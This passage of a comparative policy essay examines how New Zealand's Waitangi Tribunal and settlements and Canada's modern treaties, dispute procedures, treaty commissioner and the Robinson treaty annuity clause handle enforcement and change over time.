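The Tribunal has hardly used this power. It made its first such order in 1998, for land in the town of Tūrangi, and the parties settled within the 90 days. The Tribunal has generally preferred to let negotiations continue, and the courts have had to push it to hear some applications. One came from Alan Haronga for the Māori owners of land at Mangatū, near Gisborne, which the Crown had acquired in 1961 and later planted with forest. According to the judgment in *Haronga v Waitangi Tribunal*, the owners applied because the proposed settlement of 2008 would have let the local claimants buy the forest only with their settlement money, while the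 owners wanted the land back without any reduction in the rest of the offer. The Tribunal declined to hear Haronga's application urgently until the Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that it had to.

### Wairarapa Moana

A later case tested whether the Tribunal could still use the power when the government wanted to settle on other terms. Early in the twentieth century, hapū from the southern Wairarapa, near Wellington, gave up their rights in two lakes. In exchange the Crown gave them land at Pouākani, in the central North Island. In 1949 the Crown compulsorily took 787 acres of that land for a hydroelectric station, which the electricity company Mercury now owns. Descendants of the hapū, organised as Wairarapa Moana ki Pouākani Incorporation, asked the Tribunal to order the return of the 787 acres. Members of another hapū, Ngāi Tūmapūhia-ā-Rangi, applied for about 10,300 hectares of the Ngāumu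 forest.

By then a trust representing the wider iwi, Ngāti Kahungunu ki Wairarapa, had agreed with the Crown to settle all of the iwi's claims. The trust responded by applying for the same two areas itself.

According to the Supreme Court of New Zealand's summary of *Wairarapa Moana ki Pouākani Inc v Mercury NZ Ltd* (2022), the Tribunal indicated in March 2020 that it was inclined to order the return of both areas, but not to the two smaller groups, because it thought the harm to the whole iwi better justified such a large remedy. Mercury, the Crown and Raukawa, an iwi with traditional authority over the Pouākani area, challenged the decision. The High Court ruled that the Tribunal had misused its power by treating the land as a "land bank" to make up for unrelated breaches. It also ruled that the Tribunal could not give the land to people from outside the area, because this would conflict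 with the rights of the local iwi.

On 7 December 2022 the Supreme Court reversed the second ruling by three votes to two. The majority thought that Māori custom might offer ways to reconcile the groups' interests, and that it was too early to rule any of them out. The Tribunal would have to consider the Pouākani applications again. All five judges agreed that Mercury had no right to be heard, although it owned the power station. The court also rejected the Tribunal's calculation of the interest the Crown would owe on compensation for the forest, because the Tribunal had blamed the Crown for almost thirty years of delay without considering other causes.

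The reconsideration never took place. The Crown and the settlement trust had signed a deed in October 2021. The Waitangi Tribunal had found that the trust had no mandate to settle these two claims, since the claimants had never agreed to it. But the *Ngāti Kahungunu ki Wairarapa Tāmaki nui-a-Rua Claims Settlement Bill* included both claims and barred every court and tribunal from considering them further. According to Te Tari Whakatau, the bill passed on 13 December, six days after the Supreme Court's judgment. The Māori Law Review (2022) describes the circumstances as "somewhat controversial" because of this timing.

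The Crown's reason was that if every hapū could pursue its own remedy while the wider iwi was settling, few iwi could ever complete a settlement, and a delay would have hurt members who had waited since the 1980s. That reason would have been just as good after a final decision from the Tribunal, but Parliament acted when the claimants might have won something more valuable than the negotiated offer. The Tribunal still has the power to bind the Crown, but since this case claimants have had to consider that Parliament may remove their claim from the Tribunal's jurisdiction.

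### Settlements and redress

The pace of settlement rose for thirty years. The Office of the Auditor-General counts 11 deeds from 1989 to 2000, 24 in the next decade and 52 in the decade after that. According to Te Tari Whakatau's *Our Annual Report* (2025), a deed with Ngāti Hāua in March 2025 brought the total to 101.

| Measure | Figure | As of |
|---|---|---|
| Deeds signed | 101, about two-thirds of those expected | March 2025 |
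| Deeds still to sign | about 50 | June 2025 |
| Settlements that Parliament had enacted | 80 | November 2024 |
| Further settlements enacted | 8 | June 2026 |
| Financial and commercial redress transferred | $2.738 billion | late 2024 |

The Office of the Auditor-General estimates that about 26 settlements are left to negotiate, far fewer than the 50 deeds still to be signed. The lower figure may leave out groups whose talks were already well advanced. At least three more groups, including Ngāti Ruapani, signed deeds in the year to June 2026. According to the National Party's *Crown settles with Ngāti Ruapani mai Waikaremoana* (2026), that group's settlement includes $24 million and adds about 12,000 hectares to Te Urewera, a former national park.

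No official body has valued everything that Māori lost, so any figure for the share returned is rough. Claimants and scholars commonly put redress at 1 or 2 percent of losses. At that rate, the $2.738 billion paid so far would imply losses of between $137 billion and $274 billion. Ngāi Tahu's estimates of its own losses start at about $12 billion, so its $170 million settlement would be at most about 1.4 percent of them. These estimates depend heavily on how one values land that became farms and cities, and on whether one adds interest, but no plausible method brings the share close to full compensation.

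The total is also small beside the government's budget. Te Ao Māori News' *A 50‑year check‑up, or a step backwards?* (2025) calculates that all the redress transferred since settlements began equals about 1.5 percent of one year's public spending. Divided among nearly one million Māori, that is roughly $2,700 each. Adjusted for inflation and the exchange rate, this is in the same range as the Indian Claims Commission's US$545 per Native person. The two countries differ more in what came with the money, because New Zealand's settlements can also return land, restore place names and give iwi a share in running rivers and mountains.

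### Do public agencies keep their settlement promises?

A settlement is a new set of promises from the Crown. About 150 public organisations are now responsible for some 12,000 commitments, according to the Auditor-General, John Ryan, an independent officer of Parliament. Some are single acts, such as transferring a piece of land, while others have no end date, such as consulting an iwi about every new conservation plan.

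Ryan's staff examined eight organisations, six of which had commitments to carry out, and spoke to three of the bodies that hold redress for iwi. All six had difficulty meeting some commitments as the settlements intended. Many of the failures were mundane. Under the settlement with Te Kawerau ā Maki, a small Auckland iwi, ministers and agencies were supposed to immediately send letters introducing the iwi to other public bodies. Eight years later, many had not. Some agencies had lost their records when they moved offices or after earthquakes, and others discovered only in 2022 or 2023 that they had missed commitments.

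Small failures can be expensive for the iwi. One agency could not transfer a large group of properties on time. Interest rates rose before the sales went through, and the iwi body that bought them expected to need up to ten more years to repay its loans. In March 2025, Land Information New Zealand, the agency that manages Crown land, still had nine forestry transfers past their five-year legal deadline, partly because of litigation and court procedures. The government has paid tens of millions of dollars in compensation for breaches like these.

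Commitments to share authority are harder to check. The 2014 settlement with Tūhoe ended Te Urewera's status as a national park and put it under a board on which Tūhoe has a majority. The Department of Conservation and Tūhoe must agree on a yearly budget and each pay half. Tūhoe's governing body considers the budgets too small, and the department admits that the roughly $2 million a year it sets aside is not enough. The department has kept to the procedure, but Tūhoe has less practical control over the land than the settlement seemed to promise.

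Ryan blames weak oversight more than hostility. Officials described a "permissive environment" in which staff felt they could put settlement work last. Ryan told members of Parliament that agencies treat settlements as transactions when they should be building relationships. He added, "Fundamentally, this is the law, and we should be complying with it" (RNZ's *Wake-up call to MPs over building relationships after Treaty settlements* (2025)). Chris Finlayson, who signed 59 settlements as minister, likewise thinks permanent civil servants are the main risk because they forget what the Crown has agreed to.

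The agencies' own figures look much better. Te Puni Kōkiri's *Whole of System (Core Crown) Report on Treaty Settlement Delivery 2025* (2025), from the ministry that now monitors settlements, states that 83.3 percent of commitments were complete or on track in July 2025, up from 76.7 percent a year earlier, and that agencies reported problems with 3.5 percent. But the agencies assessed themselves, and the figures leave out councils and other bodies outside central government, which hold about a fifth of all commitments. The percentages also count every commitment equally, whether it is to send a letter or to transfer a forest. Iwi bodies that spoke to the ministry described mixed progress and said that holding agencies to account took a great deal of time and money. The improvement is probably real, since agencies only recently had to start keeping track, but the percentage is weak evidence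 of whether iwi are receiving the most valuable parts of their settlements.

### Too weak, too slow and too cheap

Many Māori claimants complain that the Crown can investigate a wrong through the Tribunal, accept that it happened and still do nothing. In 2018 a United Nations review criticised New Zealand for "frequently ignoring" the Tribunal's recommendations. The Tribunal's defenders say its reports have brought change even though it has no power to compel it. Its 1986 report on the Māori language led to a 1987 statute that made Māori an official language, and later to Māori radio and television. Its historical reports also gave claimants an authoritative account of what had happened to use in negotiations.

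Both sides have evidence, and the Tribunal's influence seems to depend on the kind of claim. On historical claims, successive governments of both main parties wanted settlements, and a Tribunal report helped them justify the cost. On current policy, the Tribunal usually tells ministers to abandon something they have promised voters, so they have little reason to listen.

The complaint about delay is easier to measure. Te Ao Māori News reported in 2025 that the Tribunal had registered more than 3,370 claims since 1975 and completed 130 inquiries, and that about 2,160 claims were still active. Ngāpuhi, the largest iwi, has spent more than two decades trying to settle. The Crown withdrew its recognition of a single negotiating body for the whole iwi in 2019. Te Ao Māori News' *Goldsmith rejects claims Crown Māori relations are worsening* (2026) reports that ten groups of hapū will now each seek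 a mandate from their members before talks begin. Paul Goldsmith, the minister responsible, said neither side wanted to rush.

Some of this delay protects claimants, because if the Crown negotiates with leaders whose people have not authorised them, many members may reject the settlement. The number of active claims exaggerates the backlog, since one inquiry can deal with dozens of claims from the same district. But people die while they wait, and a shortage of money and staff causes part of the delay. An internal review in 2025 named addressing persistent gaps in resources as one of the Tribunal's three priorities.

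On cost, the Crown replies that settlements were never meant to be full compensation. It weighs fairness to claimants against what the country can afford, and counts the apology and the renewed relationship as part of the redress. Taxpayers today did not commit the original wrongs, and full repayment would be many times what the government has paid. Ngāi Tahu's later growth suggests that even a partial settlement can give an iwi a strong base. But the Crown's case is weakened because the Crown itself decides what it can afford. No neutral body sets the amount, and claimants who think an offer is too low can usually only refuse it and wait for another government.

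### Unelected and open-ended

Other critics think the Tribunal has too much influence, because its appointed members judge the policies of elected ministers and its work has no end date. David Seymour, the leader of the ACT Party, says governments increasingly disregard the Tribunal, so the country may need to reconsider its role (Tukaki, 2026, *The Tribunal Is Being Ignored*). New Zealand First went into the 2026 election promising to wind back the Tribunal (Tukaki, 2026, *NZ First Targets Waitangi Tribunal in Major Election Policy*).

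The charge that the Tribunal is undemocratic is hard to reconcile with its limited powers. Parliament created it, ministers choose its members, and elected governments can reject nearly everything it recommends. In the Wairarapa case, Parliament passed a statute that overrode even its one binding power. The loss of influence that Seymour cites as a reason to limit the Tribunal comes from governments ignoring it. If being ignored were a reason to limit an advisory body, any government could get rid of one by refusing its advice.

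The objection that the Tribunal's work is open-ended no longer applies to historical claims. Since September 2008, nobody has been able to file a new claim about events before 21 September 1992, and Tama Potaka, the Minister for Māori Development, said in 2025 that only five historical inquiries remained. Claims about current policy will continue for as long as the Crown makes policy that affects Māori. The legal scholar Carwyn Jones points out that Parliament created the Tribunal in 1975 to hear claims of this kind and added the historical ones ten years later. Ending its work once the historical claims are settled would therefore remove its original function.

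## How do Canada's modern treaties allow for change?

The parties to Canada's modern treaties included procedures for amending and reviewing the agreements and resolving disputes, whereas New Zealand added its tribunal long after its treaty was signed. Canada's constitution also protects these agreements from the kind of statute that ended the Wairarapa claims.

### From *Calder* to James Bay

The Nisga'a, who live in the Nass Valley in northwestern British Columbia, had never signed a treaty or sold their land. In 1913 they petitioned the British authorities to let them keep part of it permanently and to pay them for any they agreed to give up. According to Canada's Parliamentary Research Branch, the province had already sold much of the land they wanted to keep. From 1927 to 1951 federal law made it an offence to raise money for such claims. In the late 1960s Frank Calder, a Nisga'a leader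 and provincial legislator, sued British Columbia for a declaration that nobody had ever lawfully ended Nisga'a title.

In *Calder* (1973), six of the seven Supreme Court of Canada judges who heard the case accepted that Indigenous title could exist in Canadian law without a grant from the Crown. The six split evenly over whether colonial land laws had ended the Nisga'a's title. The seventh judge rejected the suit because the Nisga'a had not obtained the province's permission to bring it. The Nisga'a therefore lost, but the federal government could no longer assume that unceded land was free of Indigenous title. That August, it offered to negotiate in regions without treaties.

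Quebec was building a huge hydroelectric complex near James Bay without the agreement of the Cree and Inuit who hunted there. In November 1973 a judge ordered the work to stop, but an appeal court suspended the order within about a week. The Cree and Inuit negotiated while construction went on, which weakened their position. Under the James Bay and Northern Quebec Agreement of 1975, they received $225 million, hunting and fishing rights over large areas, and their own school and health boards. In return, they agreed to "cede, release, surrender and convey" all other claims to land in Quebec.

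The agreement was amended 30 times in its first 50 years, according to Grand Chief Paul Murdoch of the Cree Nation Government, whose testimony is in the House of Commons Standing Committee on Indigenous and Northern Affairs' *Evidence* (2026). But being able to amend the agreement did not ensure that governments carried it out. When Murdoch began work as a lawyer, the Cree had 25 lawsuits in progress, and every chapter of the agreement was in dispute. Relations improved after the Cree and the federal government reached a further agreement, which a Liberal government began to negotiate and a Conservative one signed.

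### What section 35 protects

Until 1982 Canada's Parliament could override a treaty by ordinary statute, much as the US Congress still can. In 1964 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the conviction of Michael Sikyea, who had shot a duck out of season in the Northwest Territories. A treaty protected his people's hunting, but a federal law on migratory birds overrode it.

Section 35 of the Constitution Act, 1982 "recognized and affirmed" the existing "aboriginal and treaty rights" of Indigenous peoples. An amendment the next year made clear that treaty rights include rights under existing and future land claims agreements. A statute that conflicts with the constitution has no legal force to the extent of the conflict, so a legislature can no longer end a treaty right simply by passing a clear enough law.

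Governments can still limit these rights if they can justify it. The Supreme Court set out the test in *Sparrow* (1990), a case about a Musqueam man who had fished with a longer net than his licence allowed. The government must show that it has a compelling purpose and is acting consistently with the honour of the Crown, the principle that the Crown must deal honourably with Indigenous peoples. Judges ask whether the government consulted the people affected, interfered as little as it could and, if it took property, paid fairly for it. The Court later applied the same test to treaty rights. Unlike Congress under *Lone Wolf*, the government therefore has to prove that its limits are justified.

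Section 35 is also exempt from the "notwithstanding clause", which lets legislatures suspend certain other constitutional rights for five years at a time. To change section 35, Parliament needs the agreement of seven of the ten provinces that together have at least half the provinces' population. The prime minister must first call a conference that includes Indigenous representatives, but those representatives cannot veto the change. Indigenous peoples in Canada therefore have much stronger protection than those in the United States or New Zealand, though it still depends on judges whom the federal government appoints.

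### Inside the Nisga'a treaty

The Nisga'a reached their own agreement with Canada and British Columbia a generation after *Calder*, and it took effect on 11 May 2000. It recognises that they own about 2,000 square kilometres, less than a tenth of the territory they had claimed, and that they can make laws on many subjects. The text is a schedule to British Columbia's *Nisg̱a'a Final Agreement Act* (1999).

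The general provisions make the agreement a treaty under section 35 and give it priority over conflicting federal or provincial law. One party's breach does not release the others from their obligations. Congress took the opposite view with the Delaware during the Revolutionary War.

Two other provisions would have alarmed the Native leaders who signed treaties in the nineteenth century. The first makes the written text the entire agreement, so a negotiator's spoken assurance adds nothing to it. The second bars anyone from presuming that doubtful wording favours one side, which removes the main rule American judges have used to protect Native nations. These terms are easier to defend here because the Nisga'a had lawyers and helped write the text, but the Nisga'a also bear the risk of any drafting mistake.

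The treaty has several procedures for change, and they differ most in what happens when the parties cannot agree.

| What may change | How | If the parties cannot agree |
|---|---|---|
| The treaty text, as a general rule | All three parties consent | The old text stays in force |
| Funding for public services | New talks every five years | The old funding agreement continues for two years |
| How much Nisga'a revenue counts against that funding | New talks every ten years | Principles in the treaty apply |
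| The yearly fishing plan | The Nisga'a propose it and a joint committee reviews it | The minister decides and gives written reasons for any change |
| Nisga'a rights that another people's treaty has harmed | Talks on replacement rights | An arbitrator or a court decides |

Amending the Nisga'a treaty requires the consent of all three parties. Canada consents by a cabinet order, British Columbia by a resolution of its legislature, and the Nisga'a Nation by a vote of two-thirds of the elected members of its government. For example, a document from the Legislative Assembly of British Columbia records that the three parties agreed to remove some land from a park on a Nisga'a lava bed. The consent requirement prevents a new government that wants better terms from taking away a Nisga'a treaty right on its own. But it also lets either government block a change that the Nisga'a need, and the general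 provisions do not schedule any review of the treaty as a whole.

A third party can break a deadlock by ordering a revision of the Nisga'a treaty, but only on a few subjects that the drafters foresaw. Where the treaty sends a proposed change to final arbitration, the arbitrator's decision amends the text without anyone's further consent. If Canada reduces Nisga'a rights by signing a treaty with a neighbouring people, it must offer the Nisga'a replacement rights or another remedy. If the two sides cannot agree on one, the question goes to arbitration or court, the last stage of the dispute process.

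The funding chapter of British Columbia's Act requires the parties to negotiate funding every five years for public services at levels "reasonably comparable" to those in the rest of northwestern British Columbia. The Nisg̱a’a Nation's *Fiscal Relations & the Fiscal Finance Agreement* lists education, health and social development among the services that the federal share pays for. The negotiators must consider population size, the villages' remoteness and the cost of running a government, as well as the current fiscal policies of Canada and British Columbia. The Tla'amin treaty, which British Columbia's *Tla'amin Final Agreement Act* (2013) brought into provincial law, has a similar five-year cycle.

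The parties also want the Nisga'a to depend less on these transfers over time. Every ten years they negotiate how much of the nation's own revenue should count when they set the funding. The treaty phased in the counting of this revenue over 12 years and requires a formula that does not unreasonably discourage the Nisga'a from raising money themselves. Without that requirement, the Nisga'a would gain little from a new tax or business, because the governments could pay them less.

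Funding has the weakest protection in the treaty. The duty to negotiate is a treaty obligation, but each funding agreement states that it is not a treaty, and the money depends on what the federal and provincial legislatures vote to spend. An expired agreement continues for only two years unless the parties extend it. The chapter names no arbitrator to set the amount if the parties still can't agree after that, and delay hurts the Nisga'a more than it hurts Canada.

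The Teslin Tlingit Council in the Yukon has its own modern treaty. Duane Gastant' Aucoin, a member of its executive, told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Indigenous and Northern Affairs that the council took Canada to court in 2018 over its financial transfer agreement, and that the judge required genuine negotiation in good faith. When the council later presented a budget for reviving its language, federal officials applied a formula they used for communities without treaties, which Aucoin called "take it or leave it" rather than negotiation.

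The fisheries chapter of British Columbia's Act creates a joint committee with two members each from the Nisga'a Nation, Canada and British Columbia. Each year the Nisga'a government proposes a plan for when, where and how its citizens will fish. The committee coordinates it with plans for other fisheries and sends a recommendation to the minister, who can approve or change the plan. If the members disagree, each party's representatives send their own advice. An approved plan prevails over an inconsistent federal or provincial law.

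The minister has the final say, but the decision must be consistent with the treaty. The Nisga'a can therefore challenge it in court, and the written reasons give them something specific to challenge. The committee never has to bargain over the basic share of salmon, because the treaty sets it mainly as a percentage of each year's run.

**Disputes.** The dispute chapter of British Columbia's Act takes a disagreement over the treaty through three stages:

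1. **Talks.** One party sends a written notice, and the other parties to the disagreement must take part. They have to negotiate in good faith and disclose enough information for a full discussion.
2. **Outside help.** If the talks fail, any of them has 15 days to demand a process led by a neutral person, who cannot impose a result. They have 30 days to choose between mediation, a technical panel, a neutral evaluation, a council of elders or something similar. If they cannot choose, they go to mediation.
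3. **A binding decision.** Arbitration is compulsory only where the treaty says so. On any other subject the parties to the dispute must all agree to it in writing, and otherwise one of them can sue in the Supreme Court of British Columbia.

A party can go to court earlier if it needs an urgent order or is about to miss a legal deadline. An arbitrator's award binds all three parties. They share the arbitrator's fees equally, which is a heavier burden for a nation of a few thousand people than for Canada.

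Because a lawsuit remains possible, neither government can end a Nisga'a complaint by refusing arbitration. But the intermediate steps are useful only if an Indigenous party can start them alone, and not every treaty allows this. Aucoin testified that nobody had ever used the dispute process in the Yukon's umbrella agreement, because all the parties have to agree to start it. Crown-Indigenous Relations and Northern Affairs Canada's *Guide for the Management of Dispute Resolution Mechanisms in Modern Treaties* sets out an internal approval process for arbitration, so federal officials who work directly with a treaty partner may not be able to agree to it themselves.

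### From surrender to treaties that evolve

Under the James Bay agreement, the Cree and Inuit gave up all their land rights in Quebec, defined or not, in exchange for the rights written in the text. Governments wanted this because companies would hesitate to build a mine or a dam on land that a court might later award to someone else. Many Indigenous leaders refused to sign away rights they had inherited and had no authority to sell.

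The Nisga'a treaty uses softer language. It states that Nisga'a rights continue, but "as modified" by the agreement. It also calls itself a "full and final settlement" and gives a complete list of the nation's rights. If the Nisga'a have any other Indigenous right, they release it to Canada, and they must cover any losses to the federal or provincial government from a claim based on it. In practice, these terms come close to a surrender. In 2014 the Supreme Court declared that the Tsilhqot'in, who had no treaty, held title to about 1,750 square kilometres of British Columbia. The Nisga'a had already given up the chance of a similar ruling on the rest of their territory, though they had also avoided two decades of litigation with an uncertain result.

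In 2019 Canada, British Columbia and the First Nations Summit, which represents nations negotiating treaties in the province, endorsed a policy that rejects this approach. Negotiators can no longer require a First Nation to extinguish or surrender its rights. New treaties should be able to evolve as the law and the parties' circumstances change, with regular reviews. This lets a nation accept a modest first agreement without giving up everything it failed to obtain. The governments have less certainty about the distant future but may reach a treaty sooner.

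The treaty with K'ómoks First Nation, on Vancouver Island, is a recent test of the policy. In March 2025, after about three decades of negotiation, roughly four-fifths of the K'ómoks members who voted approved it. It still needed provincial and federal legislation to take effect. The neighbouring Wei Wai Kum First Nation objected that the treaty covered land in its territory. Being able to amend a treaty later does not settle such an objection, because a neighbour is not a party and has no vote on amendments. The Nisga'a treaty is meant to protect neighbours by limiting the effect of any provision that a court finds harmful to another people's constitutional rights.

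### The Peel watershed

The Peel watershed in the northern Yukon covers about 68,000 square kilometres, almost the area of Ireland, and has very few roads. Under the Yukon's modern treaties, an independent commission proposes a land-use plan for a region like this. The territorial government and the First Nations comment on the proposal, and the commission then reconsiders it and produces a final plan. The government may approve, reject or modify the final plan for public land, which makes up most of the watershed.

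In its comments on the first version of the Peel plan, the government asked for more access for industry but did not propose detailed changes. In 2011 the commission recommended protecting 80 percent of the watershed. The government then wrote its own plan, which left 71 percent open to mineral exploration, and adopted it in 2014. First Nations and two conservation groups sued.

In 2017 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled unanimously against the government, holding that a power to modify a plan does not include a power to replace it. The government could make partial changes based on those it had proposed earlier, or respond to new circumstances, but it could not use the last step to disregard the earlier steps. The Court cancelled the 2014 plan and sent the parties back to that last step, so the government could not go back and make the detailed comments it had failed to make earlier.

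In 2019 the government and the First Nations approved a plan that protects about 83 percent of the watershed. It helped that the party that took office in 2016 had promised to accept the commission's plan. The ruling protected the treaty's procedure but did not guarantee a particular result. The procedure still mattered because it stopped the government, as the stronger side, from treating years of joint work as advice it could ignore.

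### The Nunavut lawsuit

The Nunavut agreement of 1993 is the largest modern treaty by area. It led to the creation of the territory of Nunavut in 1999, set up joint boards to manage land and wildlife, and included a promise to raise the Inuit share of government jobs to about 85 percent, their share of the population. In 2006 Nunavut Tunngavik, the organisation that represents Inuit under the treaty, sued the federal government for $1 billion. It argued that Canada had underfunded the boards, done too little to train and hire Inuit, and kept disputes out of arbitration.

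As in the Yukon, arbitration needed the consent of every party to the dispute, so a party accused of breaking its promises could prevent an impartial hearing. Nunavut Tunngavik complained that Canada had refused arbitration 17 times. Canada lost nothing at the time by refusing, and it kept the use of the money it had not spent.

The parties settled in 2015, shortly before the trial. Canada paid $255.5 million, about a quarter of the claim, and agreed to a new dispute procedure with better access to arbitration. By then, Inuit had waited more than eight years for a remedy, and a generation of young people had finished school without much of the training the treaty had promised. The new procedure may prove more valuable than the payment because it makes it harder for Canada to refuse arbitration again.

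### Have the treaties raised incomes?

In *Do better property rights improve local income?* (2015), the economist Fernando Aragón used the modern treaties to test how clearer rights to land and resources affect a community's income. He compared changes in income in places with and without a treaty, which accounts for lasting differences between communities, such as remoteness, and for national booms and recessions that affect them all. He found that the treaties raised local incomes.

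In *The Effects of Modern Treaties and Opt-In Legislation on Household Incomes in Aboriginal Communities*, Krishna Pendakur and Ravi Pendakur (2018) followed communities through the censuses from 1991 to 2011. They also looked at laws that let a First Nation take over particular powers, such as managing its reserve land, without a full treaty. They too found that modern treaties were associated with higher incomes in Indigenous households.

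But communities did not receive treaties at random. A government may have been keener to settle where a company wanted to open a mine, and the mine would have brought jobs even without a treaty. A community with capable leaders may also finish negotiations sooner and run its economy better. The treaties bring large cash payments and new government jobs as well as clearer property rights, and the effects of each are hard to separate. Incomes also don't show whether Canada delivered what it promised, since the Inuit of Nunavut could have become better off while the government was breaching their treaty.

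### Thousands of obligations

The Auditor General of Canada, who audits federal spending for Parliament, reported in 2003 that the department responsible for two northern treaties focused on the literal terms of its obligations and neglected their purpose. A Senate committee supported calls for independent oversight in 2008. Windspeaker's *Treaty Nations seek relief from costly disputes* (2026) reports that 27 modern treaties cover about 45 percent of Canada's land and sea. Eva Clayton, the president of the Nisga'a Nation, says the federal government has more than 8,000 treaty obligations, spread across about 30 departments and agencies.

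As in New Zealand, many failures occur because officials do not know what the Crown has signed. John Alan Jack, the elected chief councillor of the Huu-ay-aht First Nations on Vancouver Island, says his people repeatedly have to explain their treaty to new politicians and civil servants. More seriously, Clayton says some departments continue to disregard Nisga'a fishing rights despite the nation's pleas, and the resulting disputes divert money from services. The Nisga'a treaty had been in force for 26 years by then, and its dispute chapter had evidently not ended the problem.

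### A commissioner for modern treaties

Treaty holders began asking for an independent overseer in 2003. The federal government introduced a bill to create one in October 2024, but it died when the prime minister ended the parliamentary session the following January. According to Crown-Indigenous Relations and Northern Affairs Canada's *Question Period Note* (2026), the government introduced an identical bill, C-10, in September 2025. *Canada to have independent modern treaty commissioner* (Bulowski, 2026) reports that the House of Commons passed C-10 on 21 September 2026 and that it became law on 19 November. The next step is to appoint the first Commissioner for Modern Treaty Implementation, after consultation with treaty partners and party leaders.

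The text of the earlier version, the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-77* (2024), shows how the government designed the office:

- **Independence.** The commissioner serves for up to seven years and can have a second term. The cabinet can remove a commissioner only for cause and at the request of both houses of Parliament.
- **Investigations.** The commissioner chooses what to review or audit in any federal institution. Treaty partners and ministers can also refer a matter.
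- **Information.** Federal institutions must supply the information and explanations that the commissioner considers necessary, unless another statute specifically provides otherwise.
- **Reports.** An institution must reply in writing to draft findings. The commissioner publishes the reply in a final report to Parliament, along with any response from the treaty partners.
- **Limits.** The commissioner can recommend changes but cannot order them, award money or replace a treaty's own dispute process.

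David Wright, a law professor and former federal environmental auditor, argued for the office before the House committee. He said that no single department can see whether the whole government is meeting its obligations, and that officials will do better work if they know someone may audit it. Auditors can also examine matters that are hard to take to court, such as whether officials receive any training on treaties. Aucoin compared the commissioner's reports to the "shame totems" that Tlingit people once carved to expose someone who had broken their word, and cut down when the person put things right.

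Conservative members objected that the office would add to the bureaucracy without making departments act. Jamie Schmale told the committee that his party agreed about the problem but doubted that the office would solve it. He said the Auditor General's reports tend to attract attention for about a week, and that later audits find the same failures. His colleague Billy Morin asked how one or two audits a year could change a government with about 300,000 employees. Wright replied that a specialist could follow up more persistently than the Auditor General, and that evidence from an audit would accumulate.

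Schmale's description of the problem is persuasive, since the government had received critical audits for more than twenty years. But it better supports giving the commissioner stronger powers than having no commissioner. The evidence could also help Canada's treaty partners in court, where they can seek a binding order over a breach, while New Zealand's claimants usually cannot enforce the Waitangi Tribunal's findings. Murdoch told the committee that economic pressure had usually been the Cree's most effective tool, which suggests that embarrassment alone will not be enough.

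The office will also be small, with a budget of $10.6 million over four years, or about $100,000 a year for each treaty. It can audit only federal institutions, so it could not have investigated the Yukon government's conduct over the Peel plan. The Land Claims Agreements Coalition, which represents treaty holders, has been cautious in its expectations. Its co-chair Gloria Uluqsi, quoted in Nunatsiaq News' *Bill C-10 becomes law, creates modern treaty watchdog* (2026), said that "the real measure of success" would be whether Canada carried out its commitments and improved people's lives.

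### A tribunal whose awards bind

Canada's Specific Claims Tribunal can order the federal government to compensate First Nations, but it cannot hear claims based on modern treaties. The Nisga'a and the Inuit of Nunavut therefore still have to rely on their own dispute procedures and the ordinary courts. Since 2008 First Nations have been able to take claims to the Tribunal about broken historical treaties and about the loss or mismanagement of reserve land and money. A First Nation must first submit its claim to the minister, and can go to the Tribunal if the minister refuses to negotiate or if three years pass without a decision or a settlement. The Tribunal's members are judges, and their decisions are final apart from a limited review by the Federal Court of Appeal. They can award up to $150 million for a claim but cannot return land, compensate for cultural loss or change a treaty's terms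 for the future. Larger disputes have to go elsewhere, as the one over the Robinson treaties' annual payments did.

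## Can a formula in the agreement replace renegotiation?

A people that expects to become weaker can use an adjustment clause to bargain for later increases in payment while it still has something to offer. The results have varied widely. The Anishinaabe obtained a clause in Ontario in 1850 that produced one small increase and then nothing for almost 150 years. Two iwi obtained clauses in New Zealand in the 1990s that have already brought them about NZ$750 million.

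### The Robinson treaties

In 1845 the colonial government began issuing mining licences north of Lake Huron and Lake Superior, on land the Anishinaabe had never ceded. Their chiefs demanded compensation, and in 1849 two of them led about 100 people in a protest at a mining site. The government jailed the two chiefs, and the next year it sent William Benjamin Robinson to negotiate. The Supreme Court of Canada recounts this history in *Ontario (Attorney General) v. Restoule* (2024).

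The Crown usually paid about $10 a person each year for ceded land, but the province was broke and its officials thought this land was barren. Robinson's two treaties provided £1,100 a year for 2,662 people, or between $1.60 and $1.70 each. Chief Shingwaukonse asked repeatedly for $10 and Robinson refused. He did, however, offer something that no earlier treaty had contained, a link between the annual payment and the future value of the land. The clause had three parts:

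- If the territory ever produced enough for the government to raise the annuity "without incurring loss", the annuity "shall be augmented from time to time".
- Each person could receive at most £1 (about $4) a year, unless the Queen was "graciously pleased" to allow more.
- If the population fell below two-thirds of its 1850 level, the annuity would shrink in proportion.

The reduction was automatic, but any increase above $4 depended on the Queen's generosity. Robinson evidently knew how to write a formula that left no discretion, but he used one only where it could save the Crown money.

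In 1875, after years of petitions, Canada raised the payment to $4. It did not start paying the arrears for 1850 to 1874 until 1903, because Canada, Ontario and Quebec were arguing over which of them owed the money. The payment has not risen since 1875. About 43,500 people were entitled to it in 2017, so it cost the Crown roughly $174,000 a year for more than 100,000 square kilometres of land, including the mining city of Sudbury.

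### What the Supreme Court decided

The Lake Superior nations sued in 2001 and the Lake Huron nations in 2014. The trial judge, Justice Hennessy, read the $4 figure as a limit only on what each individual could receive. On this reading, the payment to the nations as a whole could rise without limit, and the Crown owed them a "fair share" of its net revenue from the land. She rejected Ontario's argument that the treaties contained an unwritten promise to adjust the annuity for inflation, which would probably have cost the province much less.

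In July 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the reading that had favoured the nations. No treaty had ever divided an annuity into collective and individual parts, and the Court doubted that a province with no money would have promised an unlimited share of its future revenue. An appeal court had pointed out that such a promise costs a poor government nothing until the revenue arrives. The Supreme Court accepted that this was possible but found no evidence of it in Robinson's diary or reports.

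The Court held that the Crown must pay up to $4 whenever it can afford to. Above that "soft cap", it must consider from time to time whether it can pay more, then decide whether to pay more and how much. It has to weigh the needs of the Anishinaabe and what it has earned from their land against the needs of everyone else. Courts can review its decision. Bankes (2024) points out that the duty to carry out the promise diligently comes from the honour of the Crown, not from fiduciary principles. A fiduciary would have had to put the interests of the Anishinaabe first.

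Justice Mahmud Jamal wrote that the Crown had "lost the moral authority to simply say 'trust us'". But he gave the Crown six months to negotiate over past payments with the Superior nations, which had claimed about $126 billion, roughly two-thirds of Ontario's annual revenue. If the talks failed, the Crown would set the compensation itself, though a court could replace its figure if it was dishonourable. He reasoned that the treaty promised that the Crown would use its discretion, not that it would pay a particular sum, and that governments are better than judges at weighing the needs of a whole population.

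### How much had the land produced?

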